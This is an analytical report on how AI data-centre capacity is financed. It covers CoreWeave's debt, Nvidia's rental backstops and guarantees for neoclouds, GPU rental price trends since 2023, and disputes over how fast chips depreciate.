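CoreWeave's shares rose after it reported third-quarter results on November 10, but its bond yields remained high. Wheatley noted at the time of the report that some had recently passed 16%. On November 25, the 9.75% notes yielded 17.9% and traded at about 74 cents on the dollar. Anyone who had bought them at full price in April had a paper loss of about a quarter, before counting interest.

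Contract-backed borrowing held up much better. In early December CoreWeave arranged a six-year, $4.35 billion loan for another Meta contract, to buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Dalton, Georgia. Investors' orders came to about twice the size of the loan. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026) reports orders of more than $10 billion, while EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports more than $8 billion.

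The sell-off still made the new loan more expensive. Its margin is 3.00 points over SOFR, compared with 2.25 on the March loan against contracts with the same customer. The yield on CoreWeave's unsecured debt rose much more, by about eight points between July and late November. Lenders' doubts had grown a lot about CoreWeave but only a little about its contracts with Meta.

金融界 also reports that the structure keeps the December loan off CoreWeave's balance sheet. That would differ from the March loan, which has a similar structure but is included in CoreWeave's reported debt.

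CoreWeave's bonds recovered a little in the same week, with notes due in 2032 rising from 71.75 cents on the dollar to 79.25. The annual cost of insuring its debt against default through credit default swaps fell by more than two percentage points but was still more than twice its June level.

### Paying for 2027

CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts in November that the company does not intend to issue unsecured parent-level debt at current high yields through 2027. He expects less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt of any kind in that time, according to Dina. CoreWeave plans to get most of the money from customer prepayments, contract-backed loans, supplier credit and its own cash flow.

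That is a sensible choice, because borrowing $5 billion at 17.9% would cost CoreWeave about $895 million a year in interest, more than its entire interest bill for the third quarter. It would also make new capacity more expensive to finance. Suppose the owner of the example cluster borrows 72% of the cost at 6% against the contract and the rest at parent level. If the parent pays 9.75%, financing the whole cluster costs about 7.1% a year. If it pays 17.9%, the figure is about 9.4%, close to the entire return at a rental price of $3.10.

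Cape Fear Advisors sees a gap in the plan. Unsecured notes and convertibles were CoreWeave's largest source of new debt in 2026, and they helped pay for the parts of the business that contract-backed loans don't cover, whose costs will continue in 2027.

Analysts expect CoreWeave to spend about $46 billion in 2027 and use up more than $27 billion of cash, according to 金融界. If the cash figure excludes loan repayments, as free cash flow normally does, CoreWeave also needs about $11 billion for principal, which brings the total to about $38 billion. Parent-level debt would provide at most $5 billion of that, leaving around $33 billion to come from other sources.

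Management says contract-backed loans can finance 70% to 100% of the related spending. On $46 billion, 70% would be about $32 billion, so the plan could work in theory. CoreWeave's existing loans also had about $5 billion left to draw at the end of September. But CoreWeave would still need six or seven more loans the size of December's, and nearly all its new capacity would have to go to customers whose contracts lenders are willing to lend against. CoreWeave can also sell up to 35 million new shares, which would have raised about $1.9 billion at the early December price.

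Prepayments may add less funding than they seem to. Intrator and Agrawal count the $9 billion in prepayments that CoreWeave expects to collect and the contract-backed loans as separate sources of funding. But in the example, a prepayment of $23,300 reduced the loan by $15,100. Analysts may also have already included the prepayments in their forecasts of cash use.

Customers can sometimes ask for their prepayments back. Under OpenAI's agreement, if events outside CoreWeave's control delay an order by 30 days, OpenAI can cancel it and recover its prepayments for unused service. In the third quarter CoreWeave moved $1.9 billion of prepayments out of deferred revenue because the contracts had become cancellable. That part of the prepaid money is less secure than it was, although the change doesn't mean that any customer has cancelled, and CoreWeave has disclosed no refunds.

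### Borrowing less

An owner that borrows less gives up some profit in good times. Suppose a rival borrows 40% of the cost of the example cluster at 6% interest, where CoreWeave might borrow 80%. At $3.10 an hour, the rival earns about 12.5% a year on its own money, roughly half of the 24% in the table. But at the contract price of $2.80, its rental income could fall by a third before it missed a payment, compared with 13% for the owner with the full $43,100 loan.

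CoreWeave had an operating profit in the third quarter, so interest accounts for its whole loss. It lost about 19 cents for each dollar of revenue, while Nebius lost about 4 cents. This suggests that interest is much smaller relative to revenue at Nebius, although other gains and costs also affect its loss.

Nebius may not stay in that position for long. It plans to spend almost as much in 2027 as analysts expect CoreWeave to spend, but its revenue is only about a quarter of CoreWeave's. Unless customer prepayments cover most of that spending, Nebius will have to sell a lot of shares or borrow on a scale much closer to CoreWeave's.

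## Chip makers as guarantors

CoreWeave can borrow fairly cheaply against a five-year promise from Meta to rent its capacity. A neocloud that rents to start-ups for six months at a time has no such promise to show a lender, so Nvidia and its rival AMD have begun to offer backstops, which are their own promises to rent the capacity.

### Why short contracts are hard to borrow against

Companies that run models for users would rather go without chips than sign for more than a year, according to Nishball and colleagues. If the owner of the example cluster rented it out for one year at $4 per chip per hour, it would earn about $23,300 per chip after running costs. A lender that counted only this signed income, at a coverage ratio of 1.3 and 6% interest, would lend about $16,900 per chip, or 28% of the cost. The same lender would offer $43,100 per chip against a five-year contract at $2.80 an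 hour.

To lend more, a lender would have to forecast rents, and few want to. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the one-year rental price of an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That helped lenders, but a loan that depended on 2023 prices would have failed during the earlier fall from $8 to about $2.

A young neocloud also has trouble deciding whom to approach first. Shareholders want to see a customer and a lender, customers want proof that the company can pay equipment deposits, and landlords won't lease space until it has both the customer and the loan.

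### How the floor works

Nvidia's backstop typically lasts six years. Nvidia promises to rent the capacity at agreed prices, which fall over the period, and in return takes a share of any rent above this floor. Each neocloud negotiates its own floor and share, and can rent to other customers for any length of time. Nvidia has an AA credit rating, so lenders can treat the floor as income from a very safe customer.

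Nishball and colleagues work through the first year for a GB300 that rents for $6.75 an hour, with a floor of $3.68 and 40% of the rent above the floor going to Nvidia. Nvidia receives $1.23 of the $3.07 above the floor, and the neocloud keeps the remaining $5.52 of the rent.

Their illustrative price floor averages $2.36 over six years. A constant annual rate of decline would be about 18%. The table combines this floor with a market price that falls by 20% a year.

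| Year | Market price | Floor | Nvidia's share | Neocloud keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.75 | $3.68 | $1.23 | $5.52 |
| 2 | $5.40 | $3.01 | $0.96 | $4.44 |
| 3 | $4.32 | $2.46 | $0.74 | $3.58 |
| 4 | $3.46 | $2.01 | $0.58 | $2.88 |
| 5 | $2.76 | $1.65 | $0.45 | $2.32 |
| 6 | $2.21 | $1.35 | $0.35 | $1.87 |

Nvidia ends up with about 17% of the rent, close to the 18% in SemiAnalysis' own model.

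For the example cluster, this floor would support a loan of about $39,000 per chip, or 65% of the cost. The lender would want most of its money back early, because by the sixth year the floor is only 15 cents an hour above running costs.

In SemiAnalysis' model, the backstop lowers the neocloud's return from 40.7% a year to 25.4% because of Nvidia's share. The return drops to about zero if Nvidia rents everything at the floor price. Even so, most neoclouds couldn't raise the money for the cluster without the backstop. A neocloud that already has a six-year customer has no reason to pay for a backstop.

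The backstop can gain or lose Nvidia about as much as it earns from selling the chip, depending on rental prices. At the prices in the first table, Nvidia's share comes to about $35,800 per chip over six years. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75% for the quarter to October 2026, so even if it received the whole $48,000 that the example's owner pays for chips and servers, its gross profit on the sale would be about $36,000. It would lose that much on the backstop if it had to rent the chip for all six years and the computing time was worth 72 cents an hour less than the floor.

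### The deals so far

Nvidia's first large backstop went to CoreWeave. Under an agreement that CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025, Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others, worth $6.3 billion in total through April 2032. AllMind AI puts the average at $900 million a year. That is about 6% of CoreWeave's current annual revenue, or a quarter of its interest bill.

In June 2026, SharonAI announced an Nvidia backstop for up to 40,000 GB300s at a 72-megawatt site in Australia. The commitment is worth $4.88 billion over six years, or about $2.33 per GPU-hour. At the example cluster's costs, buying 40,000 chips and running them for six years would take $4.8 billion, so the backstop alone would bring in only slightly more than that.

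Later that month Firmus, an Australian neocloud, announced a backstop for a 360-megawatt cluster in Batam, Indonesia. Firmus expects the cluster to bring in $25 billion to $30 billion from customers over six years, or $11.6 million to $13.9 million a year per megawatt. Even with the backstop, Firmus withdrew a share offering of up to $5.5 billion in October, and Nvidia began to discuss investing hundreds of millions of dollars more in the company, according to Dina (2026), in *Huang*. The sell-off in neocloud shares that month probably hurt the offering, but a floor with a return of about zero also gives shareholders little reason to invest.

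AMD began offering similar deals in 2025. It told several clouds, including Oracle, Vultr, TensorWave and Crusoe, that if they bought more AMD chips, it would rent back a large part of any capacity they couldn't fill and use it to develop its own software.

On August 10, 2026, Nvidia announced a partnership to raise more than $500 billion of other investors' money for AI infrastructure. The partners are Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter*. The target equals about 7% of the more than $7 trillion of AI debt that SemiAnalysis expects to be outstanding by 2029.

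A week later, Nvidia agreed to cover up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a site in Ohio if OpenAI defaults. In return, the site will use almost only Nvidia equipment for 20 years. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated that each generation of chips there would bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, according to Peddie's *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*. She later said the guarantee applies only once financing, land, power and equipment orders are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026).

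In late October Nvidia was negotiating another kind of guarantee with Nscale, which would cover the value of a 460-megawatt building in West Virginia that Anthropic has agreed to rent. If Nscale missed its construction payments, Nvidia would make them, take over the building for a time and help find a buyer or tenant. *英伟达出手背书新兴云厂商* (龙) puts the guarantee at more than $5 billion, which is consistent with a building cost of about $12 million per megawatt. Nscale needs the money quickly because Anthropic can withdraw if the funding misses a deadline, according to *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026).

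### What Nvidia has promised

Nvidia has made up to $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, according to The Information. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to July 2026 show what makes up that total and also list the guarantee it signed in August.

| Promise | Maximum |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's lease and power payments in Ohio | $105 billion |
| Neoclouds' data-centre leases, if they default | $3.5 billion |
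| Capacity that neoclouds cannot rent to others | $36 billion |
| Leases that Nvidia has signed and plans to pass on to others | $20 billion |

By October the guarantees in the first two rows had grown to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The OpenAI part was still $105 billion, so the rest had almost quadrupled in a quarter, to about $13 billion. The widely quoted $118 billion excludes the rental floors, which Nvidia reports as purchase commitments.

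### The circular-financing argument

Critics say that Nvidia is paying for its own sales, and the example cluster shows how that could happen. Lenders put up $39,000 of the $60,000 needed for each chip because Nvidia has promised to rent it. If the neocloud raises the other $21,000 by selling shares to Nvidia, the whole purchase depends on Nvidia's cash or credit, and up to $48,000 returns to Nvidia as revenue. Nvidia records the sale at once, but most of the cost of its promise would appear only if rents fell.

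Nvidia owns shares in its customers. It bought $2 billion of CoreWeave stock in January 2026, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. By July it had invested or agreed to invest more than $7 billion in AI clouds, and its shares in all its chip customers, including the AI laboratories, were worth about $99 billion. Parekh points out that this equity helps neoclouds pay for the part of a project that lenders won't finance. Nvidia's customers also took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July, up from 45 (Tunguz, 2026).

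The equity stakes in neoclouds are too small to explain much of Nvidia's sales, though. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that buyers other than hyperscalers spent $47.5 billion on Nvidia's data-centre products in the quarter to October alone. Those buyers include industrial and other companies as well as neoclouds and laboratories, but $7 billion would still cover only a small part of a year's purchases. The stronger criticism is that the promises let neoclouds borrow money that lenders would otherwise refuse them.

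Kress told analysts in August that "we're not making loans" and that independent investors assess every deal. That is true, but banks decide how much to lend on a backstopped cluster by assuming that Nvidia ends up renting it, so they are mostly assessing Nvidia.

Nvidia also argues that backstops widen access to computing. According to Jander (2026), in *What's Up with NVIDIA's Latest Financial Model?*, the reasoning is that neoclouds with better loan terms can offer shorter contracts to smaller customers. The rental floors do serve that purpose, but they made up only $36 billion of the $164.5 billion, and by far the largest guarantee supports OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* cites a report that Nvidia allowed clouds in the programme to rent only to customers it had approved. If that is correct, the programme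 widens access less than Nvidia's description suggests.

Nvidia wants buyers that don't design their own chips, which is consistent with both the criticism and the defence. Hyperscalers do design their own, but they still spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia in the quarter to October.

The last argument in the guarantees' defence is that they are seldom used. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reports that Nvidia had paid nothing under them by that date. But Nvidia's July accounts show no purchases due under its $36 billion of capacity commitments before its 2028 fiscal year, which starts in early 2027, and the first phase in Ohio should open a year or more after that. Rents were also high for most of 2026.

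### If rents fell

A better test of Nvidia's guarantees is how many neoclouds would need them at the same time. Nvidia could easily cover a few badly run neoclouds that might need help in any year, but a fall in rents would affect everyone who owns the same chip.

In the first table, the market price never falls to the floor. It would do so in the sixth year if it dropped by about 28% a year. The H100's price roughly halved each year between 2023 and 2025. If the GB300's did the same, it would rent for $3.38 in the second year, still above the floor, and $1.69 in the third, below the floor of $2.46. Neoclouds that had signed at about the same time would then all want Nvidia to rent chips from them.

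Nvidia could afford it. As of July, its capacity commitments peaked at $8 billion in a single year, while its net income in the quarter to October was $65.3 billion. It would receive computing time in return, but it might struggle to use it all because it had already agreed to buy $29 billion of cloud services for its own research.

OpenAI's guarantee depends on OpenAI's solvency rather than on rents, but a collapse in demand for AI could hurt both. If every guarantee and commitment fell due at once, with the capacity and lease commitments unchanged since July, the bill would be $174 billion, about eight months of Nvidia's profit at the October rate.

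If buyers other than hyperscalers stopped ordering, however, Nvidia would lose about $36 billion of gross profit a quarter, nearly half of its operating income. As of July, it had also committed $279 billion to its own suppliers, mostly for memory, far more than it had guaranteed for customers.

So lenders with an Nvidia backstop have good reason to expect repayment. Neoclouds would have more trouble financing their next cluster, because Nvidia would be least willing to offer new backstops when banks were most likely to require them.

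Nvidia was already becoming more cautious before any such fall. The Wall Street Journal reported that chief executive Jensen Huang had begun to reduce financing before he resigned in November, and that Kress, his interim replacement, would probably cut it further (Dina, 2026, *‘I don’t even need you guys’*). Kress said Nvidia was taking "a very strong look" at which companies to help. Huang returned on November 23 (NPR, 2026, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*), so her remarks may not describe the policy for 2027.

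The share of Nvidia's data-centre sales that went to buyers other than hyperscalers fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in one quarter. Tunguz blames tighter financing, but a change that small could easily have come from the timing of a few large deliveries.

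## How chips lose value

In SemiAnalysis' example of an Nvidia backstop, the price floor falls by about 18% a year. A neocloud without a backstop has to forecast for itself how quickly its chips will lose value.

Engineers measure a chip's life as the years until the hardware fails. Accountants choose an accounting life in advance and spread the chip's cost over those years. Investors care most about the economic life, the years in which the chip earns more than it costs to run.

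### Hardware failure

Chips fail often, but most of them probably outlast their usefulness. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers two and a half years of error records from Delta, a research supercomputer whose chips include H100s and their predecessor, the A100, released in 2020. The GPUs' memory ran more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of their hardware, and the most vulnerable part was a small processor that manages the chip. Some errors in the links between chips did no harm, because the hardware detected them and sent the data again.

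The researchers also simulated larger systems and concluded that an operator would need 5% to 20% more machines than the work requires. Buying these spares would add about 10 to 38 cents to the example cluster's break-even price, before any running costs.

The interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training run, about 18 a year for every 100 chips, give a rough upper limit on how many chips fail permanently. The actual share should be well below 18% a year, because software and network faults cause some interruptions and a restart fixes many others. The example cluster's repair budget of $1,800 would pay to replace nearly 4% of the chips and servers every year.

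Chips can lose almost all their resale value while they still work. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a system that runs LLaMA-70B, a large language model, on second-hand V100s, Nvidia chips from 2018. The cards still work after almost eight years, but they cost about $60 each when bought in batches, 99.4% less than when new.

### Why a new chip makes an old one cheaper

Customers rent chips by the hour, but they want finished work, such as a trained model or answers to users' questions. If a new chip does three times as much work in an hour, a customer with a choice will pay at most a third as much per hour for the old one. The old chip also uses more electricity and space for the same work, so its owner has less room to cut the price.

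Performance can differ greatly between chip generations. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips now produce 30 times as many tokens per second on the most advanced models as Hopper chips did a year earlier. Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes, and Hopper is the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Part of the gain comes from software improvements during that year. AI Tech Connect's *NVIDIA B300 Maths*, citing Nvidia and SemiAnalysis, gives a cost per token up to 35 times lower on a rack of GB300s.

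In September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, about half the $6.75 charged for a B200 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). If rents followed the one-to-thirty ratio above, an H100 would rent for about 22 cents an hour, roughly what the example cluster pays for electricity and insurance alone.

The 30-fold gain applies to the largest models, which suit racks of tightly connected chips. According to SemiAnalysis, the H100 can still be the cheapest choice for some training jobs. Many customers also couldn't get a Blackwell chip in 2026, so they had to choose between an H100 and no chip.

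### When to switch off an old chip

An owner can't recover what it paid for an old chip, so that price no longer matters in deciding whether to run it. If the site has power to spare, the owner should keep the chip running as long as its rent exceeds the costs that shutting it down would save.

In the example cluster, turning a chip off would save at most $6,000 of its $10,000 yearly running cost, because the owner would still owe the landlord the other $4,000. Spread over 8,322 hours, $6,000 is 72 cents an hour. At any rent between 72 cents and $1.20, the chip doesn't fully cover its share of the lease, but the owner loses less by running it than by turning it off.

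If the site has no power to spare, an old chip takes up power that a new one could use. The owner should then replace it once the new chip would earn more per kilowatt after paying for itself:

(P × H − S − C × CRF) / K > (p × H − s) / k

P and p are the hourly rents of the new and old chips. S and s are the costs saved by stopping each one, and K and k are the kilowatts each one uses. H, C and CRF are the rented hours, the capital cost and the capital recovery factor from the break-even formula.

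Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an old one and rents for three times as much. The new chip costs $60,000, and both chips use 2 kilowatts. The required return is 10% over five years.

| Per chip | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $2.35 | $7.05 |
| Rent per year | $19,560 | $58,670 |
| Costs that stopping would save | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Yearly cost of the purchase | none | $15,830 |
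| Left per year | $13,560 | $36,840 |
| Left per kilowatt | $6,780 | $18,420 |

When chips are scarce, the owner can't buy the new one, so the old chip stays in service and earns $13,560 a year, far more than enough to justify running it. At the same rents, if new chips are available but the grid connection is full, the owner should replace the old chip at once, because the new one earns almost three times as much from the same power. When power limits supply, these figures make replacement worthwhile whenever the old chip rents for more than about 95 cents, so high rents shorten its life.

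Real chips in September 2026 were closer in earnings per kilowatt than the chips in the example. Assuming that an H100 used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and had the same running costs as in the example, it left about $15,200 per kilowatt at Ornn's prices, compared with $17,200 for a B200 at $6.75. The B200's advantage disappears if it rents for 7% less. Even an owner without spare power therefore had little reason to scrap H100s, particularly if its building wasn't suited to the newer chips.

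### Rents since 2023

The table shows hourly H100 rents from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The one-year range covers the middle half of prices in a survey of buyers and sellers. The index combines that survey with prices from marketplaces, neoclouds and hyperscale clouds, with the most weight on the hyperscale clouds.

| Period | One-year contract | Composite index |
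|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

The midpoint of the price range for one-year rentals fell from $3.05 an hour in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about a fifth a year. This is much slower than the often-quoted drop from $8 to about $2 for the H100. The $8 was probably a price for short rentals at the worst of the shortage, which few large customers paid for long.

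By April 2026, the rent on a one-year contract was back at about $2.40, only a fifth below its level three years earlier. The composite index hardly moved during the recovery. Clouds that rent on demand rarely change their posted prices, so when demand jumps they sell out before they raise prices. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February.

Short-term rents for newer chips rose far more. The next table uses Ornn's prices, which Tunguz reported in the spring, 정 in September and *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) in November.

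| 2026 | H100 | H200 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | – | $2.03 | $2.31 | – |
| Late April | – | $3.15 | $4.95 | – |
| September 7 | $3.28 | $4.56 | $6.75 | – |
| November 23 | – | $6.53 | $9.07 | $10.87 |

Posted prices were similar in the summer. Akash Network quotes August medians of $3.38 for the H100, $6.22 for the B200 and $7.98 for the B300. But no single figure is reliable. In April, buyers in private deals paid an average of $3.82 for a B200, 27% less than the listed price, according to Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?*. The B300 was cheaper than the older B200 on more than half the days when both traded, which shouldn't happen if chips were priced by performance.

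One index of completed H100 deals stood at $2.74 in mid-October. H100 rents had risen by nearly 60% in a year, according to a November 22 report.

Gerut reports that CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, described the same recovery in August, telling analysts that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. The survey supports this, since its price range for one-year H100 rentals was about the same in April 2026 as in the second quarter of 2024.

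The recovery didn't reach the oldest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* groups posted on-demand prices by chip age. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips from 2024 or later rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023, which include the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60, while the median for older chips fell 40%, from $1.77 to $1.06. These medians also shift when clouds add or drop chips, but a fall that large during a severe shortage suggests that customers no longer had much use for the oldest group.

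### Why rents rose in 2026

Most people in the business had expected H100 rents to drop sharply as Blackwell chips arrived, because the new chips do the same work much more cheaply.

Demand grew faster than expected. SemiAnalysis points to AI agents that work through long tasks such as writing software, to image and video generation, and to companies running open models. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. Tunguz found that jumps in the B200's price coincided with or followed major model releases, though labs release models so often that some of these matches could be chance.

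Supply also fell short. Memory prices soared in January 2026, and server makers raised their prices by more than the added memory cost. Some neoclouds postponed or cancelled new clusters because the returns looked too low. AI laboratories renewed their H100 and H200 contracts, in some cases at the original price, so few used chips came back onto the market. Nearly all new chips went to customers with contracts of about five years, which left few for anyone who wanted a shorter contract.

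The timing fits the rules for replacing chips. Nishball and colleagues write that data-centre capacity limited the growth of AI computing in 2025, chip production limited it in early 2026, and financing had become one of the main obstacles by July. H100 rents fell during the data-centre shortage and rose during the chip shortage. A shortage of financing should also raise rents for old chips, because companies that can't borrow to buy new ones will pay more to rent those already running. Some analysts cited by 龙 suspect that tight credit explains part of the rise in H100 rents.

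### What new supply could do

In November, contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% from October, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths, according to a SemiAnalysis survey reported in the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) cites The Information for a larger fall, of 30% to 40% within weeks, in multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips. Eugene Cheah, who runs the AI company Featherless AI, said its new leases of three to five years cost 20% less than October's average.

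A market-wide survey is a better guide to average rents than a few recent deals, but rents in the newest deals often change first. A fall in multi-year rents would hurt neoclouds more than a fall in short-term rents, because long contracts provide most of their income.

SemiAnalysis attributes the fall to new supply rather than weaker demand. 华尔街见闻 lists the main sources:

- Nvidia's backstop programme is bringing more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years.
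- SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity for short rentals before it has customers.
- About 300 megawatts that overseas customers used to rent need new tenants because of the new American export rules.

Together, these come to more than twice the power that CoreWeave had in use in September, although SpaceX will keep some of its capacity for its own models. Buyers can already reserve 20,000 GB300s for February 2027. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June that chip makers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025.

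Older chips are also starting to come back onto the market. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price in late November. The laboratories had helped create the shortage by renewing their leases, so more decisions not to renew would ease it.

SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that rents are still rising for large clusters with fast networks and falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips that don't need such networks. SpaceX rents out chips, so it benefits if customers believe this. But it is also looking to rent GB300s for its own Grok models and will accept only chips that are already running, which suggests that finished capacity is still scarce.

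New supply could therefore undo much of the rise in short-term rents within a year or so. Even then, old chips would still rent for well above their running costs. At $5 an hour, the H200 would still rent for more than twice its March price. If an H100 has the same running costs as the example cluster, its rent would have to fall from $2.74 to 72 cents an hour before the owner should switch it off. If rents fell by a fifth a year, as they did in 2023–25, that would take about six years. If they halved every year, it would take less than two.

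### Measured depreciation

Economists usually define depreciation as the rate at which the rental value of an asset from a given year declines as it ages. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) applies this definition to AI models, but it also works for chips. By this measure, the H100 lost about 21% a year until October 2025 and then gained value for at least six months.

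Gains like that come from the market, since the chip itself did not improve. One way to isolate ageing is to compare an old chip with a new one on the same day. On Ornn's prices, the H200 rented for 88% as much as the newer B200 in early March 2026 and 72% as much in late November. The H200's rent more than tripled in between, but the B200's rose even more.

Second-hand prices cover a longer period. *DumpsterCluster* collected them from eBay listings and found that an A100 sold for $1,900 in March 2026, 84.2% less than at its release almost six years earlier, an average loss of about 27% a year. The V100, two years older, lost about 48% a year on average. The researchers fitted curves to these prices and concluded that chips lose value faster as they age.

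This evidence is thin. The V100 has 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for many current models, so its price may have collapsed more because of that limit than because of its age. The shortage also raised the A100's price. Even so, the A100 kept about a sixth of its original value at an age when six-year depreciation would put it close to zero.

Straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year, can still understate a chip's loss of value in the early years. If a chip rents for $6.75 an hour in its first year, its rent falls by a fifth each year after that, and its running costs match the example cluster's, the present value of its future income over six years, at a 10% discount rate, falls by about 30% in the first year. The accounts record a loss of 17%.

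### The accounting dispute

The table shows how the accounting life changes the reported profit on one chip in the example cluster.

| Accounting life | Yearly depreciation | Yearly profit before interest | Total profit over the five-year contract | Value left in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | $15,000 | −$1,700, then $13,300 in year five | $6,500 | none |
| Five years | $12,000 | $1,300 | $6,500 | none |
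| Six years | $10,000 | $3,300 | $16,500 | $10,000 |

If the chips are worthless when the contract ends, an owner who depreciated them over six years has reported $10,000 too much profit per chip and must write off that amount.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argued that the largest technology companies shouldn't be lengthening the lives they assign to chips in their accounts, because they buy chips on a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. With a three-year life, the example cluster would record $20,000 of depreciation a year and lose about $6,700.

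Nvidia replied that its customers use its chips for four to six years, and that A100s from 2020 were still heavily used and profitable. In 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang described Nvidia's computing power as a durable, productive asset in strong demand among renters, according to 정. In March 2025, however, he had joked that nobody could give Hopper chips away once Blackwell shipped in volume.

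Companies disagree about how long a server lasts. Microsoft and Alphabet raised the accounting life of their servers from four years to six in 2022 and 2023. At the start of 2025, Meta raised its figure from five years to five and a half and expected the change to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. At the same time, Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was advancing faster. CoreWeave uses six years. Nebius used four in 2025, so it recorded 50% more depreciation a year than CoreWeave would on the same chip. Investors need to adjust for these differences before comparing the companies' profits.

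The continued use of old chips is weak evidence for the companies, because the owner in the example would keep a chip running at 73 cents an hour even though it would earn almost nothing towards its purchase price. Rents are better evidence. Duprey (2026) argues in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that current rents for older chips count against Burry. That is right so far for the H100, whose one-year rent is only a fifth lower after three years, so it has clearly not reached the end of its life.

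It is less clear that the same will hold for chips bought in 2026, because their owners paid high prices during a shortage and several new generations will arrive before the sixth year. If the example chip's market rent also starts at $2.80 and falls by 8% a year, about the H100's average rate from early 2023 to April 2026, the chip would earn back the last $10,000 in its sixth and seventh years, so a six-year life would be only slightly optimistic. If the rent instead falls by 20% a year, it would be about 92 cents in the sixth year, and the owner would have to write off nearly all of the $10,000. According to 财联社, Burry responded to the reports of falling rents by saying that if they were true, the decline had only just begun.

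CoreWeave's profits depend heavily on how long its chips are assumed to last. It had $46.7 billion of property and equipment in June, mostly GPUs, although not all of it was in use. Depreciating $40 billion of chips over five years instead of six would add about $1.3 billion to yearly depreciation, roughly as much as the adjusted operating income the company forecasts for 2026.

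## What the capacity earns after the first contract

When a customer's contract ends, the owner has working chips, a data centre to pay for and no guaranteed income. The residual value of the chips is what they can still earn or sell for.

At $2.80 an hour, the owner of the example cluster earns about $2,530 less per chip each year than a 10% return requires. Over the five-year contract, with 10% interest, these shortfalls add up to about $15,400 per chip, or 26% of the cost. The owner needs that much residual value when the contract ends to earn 10%.

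### The rent that used chips need

An owner who keeps renting out the chips can earn that $15,400 in two years at $2.27 an hour, 19% less than the first customer paid. If the chips stay rented for longer, a lower rate can earn the same amount.

| Years rented after the first contract | Rent needed per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| One | $3.24 |
| Two | $2.27 |
| Three | $1.95 |
| Four | $1.79 |
| Five | $1.69 |

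These rents are based on the next customer starting the day the first one leaves. If the chips instead sit idle for three months while the owner pays $1,750 per chip for space, staff and power, the rent needed over the rest of the two years rises from $2.27 to $2.56.

The next table gives the return on the whole investment if the chips work for two more years and are then worth nothing.

| Rent in years six and seven | Yearly return |
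|---|---|
| $2.80, as before | 12.4% |
| $2.66, or 5% less | 11.8% |
| $2.27 | 10% |
| $1.85, then $1.70 | 7.4% |
| $1.35 | 4.6% |
| None, because the owner scraps the chips | 3.5% |

If the chip's market rent started at $2.80 an hour and fell by 8% a year, the H100's average pace from early 2023 to April 2026, the chip would rent for $1.85 after five years and $1.70 after six. An owner who kept it running until its rent no longer covered its costs, in about the eleventh year, would earn a return of roughly 9%. The $1.35 is the sixth-year floor in SemiAnalysis' example of an Nvidia backstop.

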